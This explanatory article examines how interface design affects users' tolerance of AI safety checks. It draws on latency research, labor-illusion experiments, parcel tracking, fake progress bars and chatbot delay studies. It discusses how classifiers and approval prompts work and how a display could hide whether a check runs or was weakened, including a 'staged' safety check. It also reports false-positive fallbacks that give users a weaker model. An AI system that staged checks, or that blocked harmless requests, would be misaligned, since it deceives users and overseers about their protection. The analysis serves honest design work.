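# Interface design and user tolerance of AI safety friction

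## Safety friction, waiting time and what counts as tolerance

Companies that run AI assistants use safety checks. A check may examine the user's request, the model's answer, or an action the model is about to take, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Classifiers, smaller automated systems that judge whether any of these breaks a safety rule, do much of the checking. People do some of it, often the users themselves, who have to approve an action before it goes ahead.

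Most safety checks impose some delay, interruption or loss of capability on the user. This is safety friction, and tolerance is how far users accept it. Designers can make the friction less noticeable by showing the answer as it arrives, displaying progress, or letting the work run while the user does something else. It is less clear whether these designs lead people to accept the checks or only to stop noticing them, in which case few users would notice if a check got weaker.

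Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant why order 123 is late, and tells it to cancel the order if it has not shipped. Safety checks can inconvenience the customer at four points. Before the assistant answers, a classifier examines the request, and the screen stays blank until it finishes. During the answer, another classifier examines the text as it appears and may cut it off halfway. Before cancelling the order, the software stops and asks for approval. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* uses nearly the same example, a cancel-order function that cannot run until someone approves it. Finally, a classifier may flag the request as suspicious, and the system then passes it to a less capable or more cautious model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. Here the flag would be a false positive, meaning that the classifier marked a harmless request as harmful.

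These costs come in three forms:

- **Delay:** the customer gets the same answer, later.
- **Interruption:** the customer has to stop, read something and decide.
- **Substitution:** the customer gets something other than what they asked for, either a weaker model's answer or a refusal.

The company Artificial Analysis saw substitution on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article. One check can cause several kinds of friction at once, since an approval prompt both interrupts and delays. Interface design can ease some of these more than others. A designer can fill a delay with something to look at, but can do little about substitution beyond deciding whether to disclose it.

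### How an answer reaches the screen

Language models produce text in tokens, which OpenAI puts at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, each. Time to first token is the time between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. Suruliraj's IBM explainer, *What is time to first token (TTFT)?*, divides it into time spent waiting in a queue, processing the prompt, generating the first token and sending data over the network. A safety check that must finish before the model starts adds another delay.

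Streaming means showing an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* explains that without streaming, the company's service for developers generates the whole output before sending any of it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that this model, at its lowest effort setting, takes 2.27 seconds to produce the first token of the answer and then writes about 55 tokens per second. A 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens, which take a little over 7 seconds to write. The model finishes at the same moment with or without streaming, but streaming lets the customer start reading after 2.3 seconds instead of looking at an empty screen for about 9.5 seconds.

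If an added one-second safety check (an invented figure) examines the request before the model starts, the first words appear after 3.3 seconds. If it examines the finished answer before the customer sees any of it, they appear after 10.5 seconds, and the benefit of streaming is lost. Both are blocking checks, which must finish before the user sees the text or the action runs. A parallel check runs while the user already sees the text. It adds no wait, but its result can arrive too late, and OpenAI warns that partial text is harder to moderate.

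The same choice arises for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In OpenAI's kit for building them, checks on the user's input run in parallel with the model unless the developer changes the setting. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check flags a problem, which could mean a cancelled order for the shop's customer. The page recommends the blocking setting to developers who "prefer safety and cost over latency". The default therefore favours speed, and the customer cannot see which setting the shop chose.

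Partial results are finished pieces of a larger job, delivered before the rest. In *The Need for Speed in AI*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023) gives the example of a system that is asked for four images and completes the first one early so that the user has something to look at. Unlike most half-finished sentences in streamed text, a finished image is useful on its own.

With background processing, the user doesn't need to watch the screen. OpenAI offers developers a background mode for tasks that last several minutes, in which the program submits a request and checks periodically whether it has finished. The shop's assistant might spend ten minutes tracing a parcel this way and send a message at the end. Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, compares long agent runs to the batch processing of early computing, when people handed in punched cards and collected the printout the next morning.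 In a ten-minute job, the user wouldn't notice whether a one-second safety check had run.

### The 0.1, 1 and 10 second limits

Designers have long judged waits against three time limits, which Nielsen set out in his 1993 book *Usability Engineering* and repeated unchanged thirty years later. A result that appears within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, as if the user had caused it directly. If it takes up to about 1 second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought. They can hold their attention on the task for about 10 seconds, and after a longer wait they need time to find their place again. Nielsen recommends a progress bar or a percentage for waits of more than 10 seconds. Some displays also describe the work being done on the customer's or user's behalf, which is called operational transparency.

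Nielsen says he based the limits roughly on Robert Miller's *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968). Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, was arguing against a single standard. He listed seventeen kinds of response and gave most of them their own limit. Feedback on a key press should come within 0.1 seconds, the next page of a text within one second, and the response to a routine request within two. Loading a program may take 15 seconds, or even a minute, because the user can spend the time arranging notes. He observed that a silence of more than four seconds in human conversation becomes embarrassing. He thought the system should free the user to do other work if a wait will exceed 15 seconds.

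Miller based his reasoning on short-term memory. A person in the middle of a task holds several things in mind and may forget them during a wait. When the person completes a step, a moment Miller called "closure", they have less to remember, so a wait does less harm. He even recommended delaying an error message by two seconds so that the user could finish the thought. If he was right, an approval prompt disrupts the user less at the end of a step than in the middle of one, even if it takes just as long to answer.

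Miller called his figures "the best calculated guesses by the author" and asked for tests in real workplaces, on people with dozens of hours of practice. In *Magic numbers*, Dubuc (2018), then a performance engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, concluded that neither Miller nor Nielsen had run any such tests. He cited a 2017 experiment by Forch, Franke, Rauh and Krems, in which twenty students began to notice a lag in mouse-based tasks at between 34 and 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. A later reply on the Web Performance Calendar, which had also published Dubuc's article, argued that the same result supports the 0.1 second limit, since Nielsen had only ever said "about". Both readings are fair, because 65 milliseconds is the same order of magnitude as 100 but does not support using 100 as a strict cutoff. The experiment has no bearing on the limits of 1 and 10 seconds.

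Miller's paper cites laboratory work on how well people tell two intervals apart, so Dubuc goes a little too far in calling it a purely subjective essay. For intervals of 2 to 4 seconds, people noticed a difference of about 8 percent three times out of four. For intervals of 6 to 30 seconds, the difference had to be 10 to 15 percent. By these figures, the hypothetical one-second check would be obvious when it lengthens a wait from 2.3 to 3.3 seconds, but barely noticeable when it lengthens one from 9.5 to 10.5. The people tested were giving the intervals their full attention, though, and Miller expected ordinary users to miss larger differences. Users may also notice a delay without minding it.

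Chatbots give another reason to treat the limits as rough. Someone who uses a button or a menu knows what it will do and is only waiting for it to happen. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can know in advance what a language model will write, and that a pause in a conversation carries meaning. People may take it for thought or for a fault. In the paper's experiment, participants rated answers that began after 2 seconds as less thoughtful and less useful than answers that began after 9 or 20. Tan and colleagues treat the old limits as approximate regions in which the nature of the experience changes.

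Nielsen partly disagrees. He argues that limits on waiting time come from the human brain, so they apply to AI tools as they did to earlier technology. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nielsen is writing about attention, while Tan and colleagues are writing about what people conclude from a wait. A user can lose focus after ten seconds and still think more highly of the answer because of the wait.

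Chatbot delays also vary for reasons that users cannot see. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the time to first token of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with its reasoning switched off, at 1.32 seconds for a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds for one of about 850,000. Prompt length alone can therefore push the delay past both Nielsen's ten seconds and Miller's fifteen. A user might attribute a wait that long to a long document, a busy server, extended reasoning or a safety check, and cannot tell which from the wait alone.

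### Three measures of tolerance

Researchers and companies can find out whether users accept safety friction by asking them, by tracking whether they keep using the product, or by counting how many turn the safeguard off. People often treat these three measures as equivalent.

Ratings are the easiest measure of tolerance to collect, but they vary with how the friction is presented. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of AI refusals, found that adding an explanation made users more satisfied when refusals were infrequent but not when they were frequent. It also cautions that dissatisfaction alone is not enough reason to relax a refusal policy. Continued use doesn't necessarily show tolerance, because people stay with a product for many reasons, including that their employer pays for it and offers no alternative.

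Switching a safeguard off is the most direct sign that a user rejects it, but only some systems allow this. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes one in which a separate language model comments on risks in a chat without ever blocking it, and users can pause the analysis or change its sensitivity. Most users of commercial chatbots cannot control the company's filters in this way. Even when a safeguard stays on, users may not read its warnings because of habituation, the decline in attention to a warning or prompt that people see repeatedly.

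The same design change can raise tolerance by one measure, leave it level by another and lower it by a third. In an invented example, an accounting firm gives 100 employees an assistant that sends emails to clients. An eight-second check looks for confidential data before each email is sent. At first the screen shows nothing during the check. The firm then adds a display that lists the steps of the check and links to the settings. The average rating rises from 2.9 to 4.1 out of 5. The number of employees who use the assistant stays at 96, because the firm has no other assistant. The number who have turned the check off rises from 10 to 35, because the link showed them how.

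None of the three figures measures whether the check works. Suppose the same update also replaced the classifier with a cheaper one, and the firm then sent 50 test emails containing confidential data through each version. The old classifier stops 45 and the new one stops 20. The display and the ratings would look the same in both cases. Only a test that counts the harmful items the check stops and the harmless ones it flags would reveal the change.

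Researchers seldom measure safety and usability together. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, criticizes technical work on guardrails for scoring only the accuracy of refusals and leaving out the user's experience. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) finds a similar gap in work on agents: none of the three enforcement systems it discusses comes with a combined measure of safety and usability. The same paper draws on 2016 work by Cox and colleagues on "microboundaries", small deliberate interruptions that keep a person in control of an automated process. These interruptions complicate any plan to minimize friction. The delay from a filter is a side effect, so a faster filter that catches as much is better. But an approval prompt works by interrupting the user, so it gives no protection if the user doesn't have to stop for it.

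Interface design might make users more tolerant of safety checks in two ways. It might make real checking more acceptable, so that the check catches what it caught before but users mind it less because the wait seems shorter, is better explained or is spent on something else. Or it might hide whether checking happens, so that users are just as content when the check is weak, late or missing, because they respond to the display and never see the check. Both hypotheses could be true of the same product. Higher ratings are consistent with either one, so a study has to vary the check while keeping the display constant to tell them apart, or at least measure what the check catches before and after the display changes.

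## Travel-search experiments on showing work during a wait

Travel websites often list the airlines they are searching while the customer waits for fares. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether this display changes what people think of the service. "Labor illusion" is their term for the impression of effort that such a display creates. They ran five experiments on simulated websites with preset results, so they could vary the wait and the display while showing everyone the same flights.

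In the first experiment, 266 people looked up the same trip on a rebranded copy of a popular travel site. One group got the results at once. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds and watched a progress bar fill at a steady rate. Some saw only the bar. The rest also saw a changing list of the sites being searched, with fares appearing as the site seemed to find them. The list differed only in speed between shorter and longer waits.

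Participants then answered four questions on a seven-point scale about the service's quality, whether they would use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve. Those who watched the search rated the service 5.36 on average, compared with 4.96 among those who saw only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, but those who watched the search gave higher ratings at every wait length.

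In the second experiment, 118 participants each used two rival sites that returned identical flights and prices, one instantly and the other after 30 or 60 seconds, and then said which they preferred. When the slower site showed its work as it searched, 62 percent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 percent after a 60-second wait. With only a progress bar, the figures were 42 and 23 percent. If the participants were split evenly, only about 30 saw each combination of display and wait. The evidence for a difference between the two displays is therefore much firmer than the evidence that most people prefer the slower site when it shows its work. The participants were also not booking a real trip when they gave their preferences.

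### From visible work to higher ratings

Buell and Norton explain the effect in three steps. Customers who see work in progress believe the company is making an effort. This perceived effort makes them feel grateful and inclined to give something back, which Buell and Norton call reciprocity. They then value the service more highly.

Their third experiment, with 143 people, tested this account against two simpler ones. The display might just inform people about how much work a search involves, or it might make them less uneasy while they wait. To test the first idea, the researchers showed some participants a list of about 100 sites that the service was "preparing" to search, followed by 30 seconds of the progress bar alone. This group rated the service at 4.49, compared with 3.82 among people who saw only the bar and 5.13 among people who watched the search.

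The group that saw the list in advance believed the service had searched 53 sites on average, while those who watched the search estimated 28. The people who watched valued the service more even though they thought it had searched fewer sites. Unease did not differ reliably between the groups, which counts against the second idea.

Participants also rated the site's effort and their own gratitude, and the researchers estimated how strongly each step predicted the next. On a standardized scale, where 0 means no link, the display predicted perceived effort at 0.23, effort predicted reciprocity at 0.58, and reciprocity predicted value at 0.68. The product of the three is about 0.09 for the whole chain. The first link is the weakest, and it is the only one a designer controls.

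The evidence that the effect works through perceived effort and gratitude is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Participants rated effort, gratitude and value after the same search, and one gratitude question asked how positive they felt toward the company, which is close to asking whether they liked the service. None of the five experiments included a lively animation unrelated to the search, so some of the benefit may come from having something to watch.

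The fourth experiment varied both how much the site searched and whether it showed the search. All 116 participants waited 30 seconds. For some, the site searched 3 sources and returned 15 results, while for others it searched 36 sources and returned 433. The best flight was the same in both cases. Showing the search raised the average rating from 4.46 to 4.89, along with satisfaction and the intention to use the service again. The amount of searching had no significant effect on any of these measures.

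Buell and Norton conclude that the amount of work doesn't appear to play a significant role in the illusion, but their figures leave some doubt. Showing the search added 0.21 points when the site searched 3 sources, which could be chance, and 0.69 points when it searched 36. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference between those gains. But even if the difference is real, participants had a cue that users of an AI product would lack, because the screen showed how many sources the site was searching. Even with that cue, people who saw 36 sources guessed 13 on average, and people who saw 3 guessed 7. If a company replaced a safety classifier with a weaker one behind the same message, users would have even less evidence of the change.

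### Long waits and poor results

The fifth experiment used a simulated dating site called "Perfect Match", which 280 people tried in a laboratory. They entered their preferences and waited 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Some saw a counter tick through 127 possible partners while the site listed the traits it was comparing. Everyone then received the same fictional profile with a compatibility score of 96.4 percent, but the photograph varied. A separate group had rated the photographs as attractive, average or unattractive.

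Among people shown an attractive photograph, those who watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it 4.06, and those who got an instant result rated it 3.34, a difference that just missed the usual standard of significance. When the photograph was unattractive, watching the site work for 15 seconds lowered the rating to 2.47, compared with 3.24 for an instant result and 3.23 for a wait with only a progress bar. The lowest rating in the experiment, 2.10, followed 30 seconds of visible work and an unattractive match. Buell and Norton infer that people blame a service that works visibly hard and still produces a poor result.

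A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model, is also a poor result for the user. If the dating result carries over, a visible safety check that ends in a refusal could annoy users more than a silent one would.

Showing work helps less when the wait is long. The benefit began to decline after 30 seconds on the travel site and after 15 seconds on the dating site. Buell and Norton suggest that expectations explain the difference, since people are used to flight searches taking longer than searches of a dating site's own members. They doubt that anyone would be happy to wait 30 seconds for a Google search, whatever Google displayed in the meantime.

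### Parcel tracking and the end of the wait

Real work progresses less steadily than a simulated search, and an honest display shows the pauses too. In *Operational Transparency*, Bray (2023) studied this using records from Cainiao, the logistics arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. The sample covers 4.68 million deliveries from January to July 2017. Customers could track each parcel in an app, and afterwards they rated the delivery from 1 to 5.

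Across Bray's sample, customers gave higher scores for the same delivery time when the activity came late. He chose two parcels to illustrate this because they are extreme. One passed through three facilities within a day of the order, then sat for more than four days before it arrived, and the customer gave it a 1. The other hardly moved for six days, then had a steady run of updates before delivery. It took about a day and a half longer than the first parcel, but the customer gave it a 5.

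The average effect is small. For a delivery that takes 100 hours, moving the average tracked event from hour 20 to hour 80 raises the expected score by about 0.05 points, roughly the same gain as delivering the parcel at hour 73. Scores had little room to rise, since 89 percent were already 5s.

Late activity might only be a sign of something else that lowers ratings, such as a rude driver who also delivers late. Bray therefore used shifts in timing unrelated to the driver, such as weekends, holidays and delays at the warehouse before the carrier took over. The effect remained, but its size depended on the method. By the same arithmetic as before, late activity was worth about 13 hours of faster delivery when he used the warehouse delays, and 65 to 70 hours when he used weekends or other calendar events. The pattern also appeared in 7.78 million deliveries that he had first left out, though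 it was weak for parcels with guaranteed next-day delivery.

Bray offers several explanations. People judge an experience largely by how it ends. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for a shorter and a longer period. Most chose to repeat the longer one because the water was slightly warmer at the end. A fast start also raises customers' hopes, so they are disappointed if updates stop later. And customers check more often when they expect the parcel, which makes them more likely to notice late updates. The most valuable updates came when 85 to 95 percent of the delivery time had passed, late enough to be fresh in memory but early enough for the customer to see them.

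In restaurants, letting customers see the work can also improve the work itself. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, a later paper on food service, reports experiments in which customers and staff could see each other. Customers' quality ratings rose by 22.2 percent and throughput times fell by 19.2 percent. Employees felt more appreciated when they could see the customers. This gives no reason to expect a classifier to perform better when users can see it working.

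These studies all concern shopping and services, and none tested a safety check, so applying their results to AI safety friction is an inference. The mechanism Buell and Norton propose may not carry over, because it depends on effort made for the customer. A flight search is clearly for the customer's benefit, but a classifier that looks for dangerous requests mostly protects other people and may block the customer's request. Users might be grateful for a check that catches errors in their answer but resent one that makes them feel like suspects. Participants also used the sites only once or twice and could not turn off the wait, so the experiments measured tolerance by ratings and stated choices, not by whether people leave a safeguard on.

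### Progress displays that show no progress

The simulated sites earned higher ratings without doing the work they displayed. Commercial products can also display work they aren't doing. TurboTax, an American tax program, showed customers an animation in which a tax form lit up line by line, with a message that the program was looking over every detail. The journalist Kaveh Waddell reports in *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars* that he and a colleague read the website's source code. They found that the animation ran for the same length of time for every customer and did not appear to contact the company's servers once it had started. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, told him that it used such design elements to give customers "peace of mind that their returns are accurate". The program may well have checked the returns earlier, but the animation was not evidence that it had.

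Other companies slow down real work. Birchtree's *Intentionally Slowing Down the User Experience* quotes a statement in which Facebook confirmed that it showed its account security checks more slowly than its systems ran them so that people could follow each step. *Slower by Design* recounts that the bank Wells Fargo slowed its app's eye scanner because customers did not realize it had worked.

Designers often add such delays because users distrust speed. In *The Labor Illusion and Ethically Deceptive Design*, the designer of a phone-plan recommendation tool recalls that test users took instant answers for a canned sales pitch. The team added a delay, varying its length at random so it would not seem fake, and users became engaged with the results. This is one designer's recollection, without a controlled comparison, but it agrees with Buell and Norton's second experiment.

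Progress bars are also unreliable for a more ordinary reason. Computers work unevenly, so an accurate bar stalls. In *Truth, Lies and Progress Bars*, Sticka (2025) remembers a bar in security software that advanced every few seconds whatever the program was doing, then jumped to 100 percent when the program finished. An engineer on the project called it "complete nonsense". According to the Oxford Internet Institute, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recommended a mild distortion in which the bar understates progress at first and speeds up at the end, because this makes the process seem faster. Bray's customers rewarded work that actually finished strongly, but this bar only changes how progress is displayed.

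### The case for benevolent deception

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, defend some of these practices. They define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Deceptive design is already common, but they say its stigma has led researchers to focus on eliminating the malicious kind and ignore cases that help people, leaving designers without principles for telling the two apart.

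Some of their examples are hard to object to, such as experimental rehabilitation robots that understate how much force a patient is using so that the patient tries harder and recovers faster. Others are less clear. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* recounts that when early electronic telephone exchanges misrouted a call, engineers let it go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again. This spared them an error message but also led them to believe that the system never failed.

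Adar gave Waddell three rules for keeping deception benevolent. Designers should prefer an honest solution if there is one, the deception should measurably improve the product, and users should say they prefer it if asked. In an interview for Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, he added that deception is easier to defend when it serves a goal the user has chosen, and that honesty is generally the best option.

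The industrial designer Dieter Rams held the opposing view, that good design is honest. The University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?* explains his objection that dishonesty gets people to accept a product without the hard work of making it good. Buell and Norton have a similar worry. They call it ethically unproblematic to reveal real work, but say that creating an illusion of work comes closer to an ethical boundary. They also warn that customers who suspect manipulation may stop giving credit for effort. Their experiments did not test how ratings change after customers discover the manipulation.

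A staged safety check, which is displayed but never run, does badly under Adar's rules. The product could honestly run a check and display it, or display nothing. The staged version might improve ratings, but it would give users no protection, whereas the patient with the robot still gets the exercise. It is also hard to see why users would prefer it if asked, because someone who believes that software has checked an answer may not check it themselves.

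### When "checking this answer for safety" is true

Suppose the online shop's assistant shows the message "checking this answer for safety" for three seconds before it tells the customer about order 123. The message is true only if a check is running at that moment and examining the answer. It would be false if a classifier had read only the customer's request, or if the company had skipped its usual check because its servers were busy.

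The message can also mislead by staying up after the check ends. If the classifier finishes in 0.2 seconds and the message stays up for three, the customer spends the remaining 2.8 seconds waiting for the display and will naturally blame the check. Facebook's slowed security display has this problem, although the checks behind it were real. An honest interface removes the message when the check ends, or shows afterwards that the answer has passed.

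"Checking" also implies that the result can affect whether the answer is shown. If the software records the verdict but shows the answer regardless, the message is misleading even though a classifier is running. With a parallel check, the customer is already reading the answer, so the message would have to make clear that it could still be withdrawn. The word "safety" can also overstate what the software does. A filter that looks only for leaked card numbers should be described that way, because a customer might otherwise assume that the advice had been checked too.

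A message can meet all these conditions even if the classifier it describes is poor. It would still be true that the shop had checked the answer, just as the travel site in the fourth experiment still had a search display when it covered only three sources.

Developers can check whether the message shown during a wait depends on the classifier by switching the classifier off in a test copy of the product. If the message still appears, it doesn't. Customers can't run this test. Waddell could expose TurboTax's animation because its code ran in his browser, but an AI company's classifiers usually run on its own servers. Customers also can't rely on whether the wait varies from one answer to the next, since the designers of the phone-plan tool varied its wait at random.

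## Experiments that delay chatbot answers

Tan and colleagues tested whether the length of time people wait for a chatbot's answers changes what they think of the answers and how they use the chatbot. The final sample was 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each earned $4 for a session of about 25 minutes.

Participants did three written tasks with help from GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan for a school collaboration platform. The rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist. The researchers also assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Their server held back every answer for that long, then streamed it at 25 tokens per second.

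After the third task, participants rated the answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 with the 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. Ratings for both longer delays were reliably higher than for the shortest one, but did not differ reliably from each other. Usefulness averaged 6.19 with 2 seconds and 6.44 with 9. The paper's abstract describes answers after 9 to 20 seconds as more useful than answers after 2, but the difference in usefulness between 2 and 20 seconds was not significant.

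The delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, including trust, which averaged between 5.80 and 6.19 in every group. Frustration stayed between 10 and 17 on a 100-point scale. People who waited 20 seconds for each answer sent about as many prompts as people who waited 2. The number of prompts varied more by task, averaging 6.2 for creation and 5.1 for advice.

### Delay as a sign of thinking

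Tan and colleagues then asked participants whether they had noticed any delay. About 27 percent of the 2-second group said yes, as did 66 percent of the 9-second group and 82 percent of the 20-second group. Almost one in five people in the 20-second group reported no delay, even though they had waited that long for every answer. They may have taken the pauses for normal turn-taking, or forgotten them.

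When the 140 people who had noticed a delay described how it affected them, 45 percent said it made little or no difference. About 31 percent said the AI was thinking or processing, which led some of them to expect a better answer. About 14 percent suspected a technical fault, including one person who wondered whether their internet had cut off, and 7 percent described frustration or anxiety. Twelve people said they had changed how they prompted, for example by putting more into each message, and seven of them were in the 20-second group.

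Tan and colleagues connect the higher ratings to the effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by apparent effort. The labor illusion rests on a similar idea, although the screen in this experiment didn't show any work being done. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that ratings were higher. Only 43 of the 240 participants mentioned thinking or processing, and the question included "thoughtfulness" as something the delay might have affected. The published analysis doesn't link participants' explanations to their ratings.

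If the explanation is right, users would give the model credit for time that a safety classifier had used. They would tolerate the wait without knowing that a safeguard caused it, and if a company removed the safeguard, users might think its answers had become less thoughtful.

### Small effects and excluded participants

Ratings of thoughtfulness and usefulness each differed by about 0.3 standard deviations between the 2-second and 9-second delays, which is a small effect. With about 80 people per delay, an experiment has roughly even odds of detecting a difference of that size, so Tan and colleagues could have missed effects on trust and prompting as large as the ones they found. The positive results could also be luck, because the researchers tested seven ratings. A strict correction for seven tests would require a p-value of about 0.007 or lower. The thoughtfulness result just meets that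 standard, but the usefulness result, at 0.028, does not.

The researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 percent longer than the assigned delay. This rule allowed an overrun of 4 seconds in the 20-second group but only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, so a slow connection could more easily disqualify someone in the 2-second group. The paper doesn't report how many people each group lost, and the final group sizes of 79, 80 and 81 don't show this. Excluding people after random assignment can leave groups that differ in more than the delay.

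Unlike ordinary users, participants also had to finish the tasks to get paid, which gave them a reason to stay. They had no faster chatbot to switch to and no work deadline. Everyone saw streamed text, so the experiment cannot show whether streaming made the wait easier to accept. The researchers gave no reason for the delay, so the ratings are weak evidence of how users would judge a wait they know comes from a safety check. Most real checks may also add much less time than the 7-second difference between the two shortest delays.

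### Voice agents that say "hmm"

An experiment with spoken conversation produced nearly the opposite result. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Katebi and colleagues (2025) had 54 people at a university talk to nine virtual reality characters who worked in settings such as a shop, a hotel and a museum. A language model wrote the characters' replies during the conversation.

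A character began its reply after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. In some conversations, it stood facing the participant during the wait. In others, the researchers used an "artificial filler", a rotating icon above the character's head with a processing sound. In the rest, they used a "natural filler", in which the character struck a thinking pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Every participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and filler.

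Longer delays worsened all six ratings. Without a filler, characters that took 6.5 seconds to reply seemed less competent and less engaging than those that took 1.5 seconds, and talking to them felt more awkward. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a favourite character that had replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 chose a least favourite that had taken 6.5 seconds. If participants had chosen at random, about 18 would have done so in each case.

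Natural fillers made the replies seem quicker at the two longer delays, but they didn't significantly improve any of the other five ratings. The icon and sound didn't significantly affect any of the ratings. But after a video explained the three options, 35 people ranked natural fillers first for future products, 12 preferred the icon and sound, and 7 preferred neither. A company that relied on these stated preferences would overestimate how much fillers improved the conversations.

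Maslych and colleagues recommend keeping delays under 4 seconds. Their data support faster replies in general, but they tested only three delays, too few to locate a threshold. Without fillers, only perceived speed and engagement differed significantly between the 4.0-second and 6.5-second delays.

A 6.5-second delay made the voice agents seem less competent, while a 9-second delay made written answers seem more thoughtful. The results may differ because silence becomes uncomfortable sooner in speech, as Miller observed in 1968. They may also differ because each person in the virtual reality experiment met both fast and slow agents and could compare them, whereas Tan and colleagues gave each person a single delay. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which reason matters more. If the comparison matters more, people who also use a faster chatbot will be less patient than the ratings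 from Tan's experiment suggest.

### Streamed answers against answers shown all at once

There is little peer-reviewed evidence on streaming. The closest laboratory test, *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025), asked 297 people to imagine they were writing a story or business document with an AI tool. Participants pressed a button and watched the tool add prepared text at different speeds. The fastest setting, 6,000 words per minute, displayed a short sentence in less than a tenth of a second, which is close to showing text all at once.

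Participants rated the quality of the text slightly but reliably lower on the fastest setting than at 600 words per minute, a little above reading speed. The ratings were 0.82 and 0.96 on a scale from -2 to 2. Trust did not differ significantly between any two of these speeds and a much slower one. One participant said the slow display "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power".

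*Worth the Wait?*, a preprint by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), reports a much larger difference. It uses records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site saved money by reusing some answers. If a model had recently answered the same opening question, a random draw decided whether the visitor got a fresh, streamed answer or a stored one. The developers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a server fault cut the pauses short. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, while the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

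Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Excluding ties, the same text won 57 percent of its votes when visitors watched it being written and 29 percent when it appeared almost at once. Visitors who saw the instant version were also less likely to call it complete and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect.

Asking people to choose between two answers can turn a slight preference into a large gap in votes. When Chen and colleagues counted ties as half a win, the penalty for a stored answer fell to about 16 percentage points. Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a fresh answer alongside. When both answers were fresh, 5.6 percent received a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a stored answer next to a fresh one, but only 1.4 points lower when both were stored. An ordinary chatbot shows one answer at a time, so the penalty there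 is probably closer to 1.4 points. The questions were also unusual, because the site could only reuse answers to questions people had asked before, such as the capital of France.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. People may assume that less work went into an instant answer, or they may find text easier to follow when it arrives gradually. To distinguish between them, they propose showing people the same streamed text and telling half of them that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If the people who were told this thought less of the answer, perceived effort would be the more likely cause. They also cite an experiment by Jin and Gong, published in 2026, in which people accepted answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

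These results don't apply directly to a safety check that holds back a finished answer. The stored answers on compar:IA appeared all at once and early, whereas in the online shop example, a check on the finished text would make the whole answer appear only after 10.5 seconds. The long wait might restore some of the credit for effort or add to the annoyance. Developers would need a study that compares a streamed answer with the same answer shown in full when the stream would have ended, and none of these studies did.

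### Slow answers and follow-up questions

Chen and colleagues also studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA in which both answers were streamed. To separate the effect of waiting from that of question difficulty, they used days when heavy demand slowed a particular model. Slower answers did not win more votes. But when the wait doubled, the chance that the visitor asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1 percent.

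Most of that loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were around one to two minutes. By the same estimate, a safety check that adds one second to a typical 20-second answer would reduce follow-up questions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a separate set of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, users were also less likely to continue after a slow reply. The effect was clearest for the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4-class models, the estimate based on busy periods was indistinguishable from zero.

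These figures measure continued use, which Tan and colleagues could not observe freely because their participants had tasks to finish. They measure tolerance imperfectly, since a person may also stop because the answer was good enough. But visitors may also leave when a delay slows both answers equally. Continued use reflects this effect, while votes do not, because the delay gives neither answer an advantage.

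Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow their answers, though they also want users to know about the pacing or control it. Chen and colleagues see no support in their data for adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful. Their advice is better supported for real products, because their users were free to leave. But their data don't disprove the laboratory result, because Tan and colleagues delayed the first word of an answer, while Chen and colleagues measured the time until the last one.

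### The same delay with a different label

Some studies have tested what a chatbot displays during a wait, but they did not test a message about safety. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." made a chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy.

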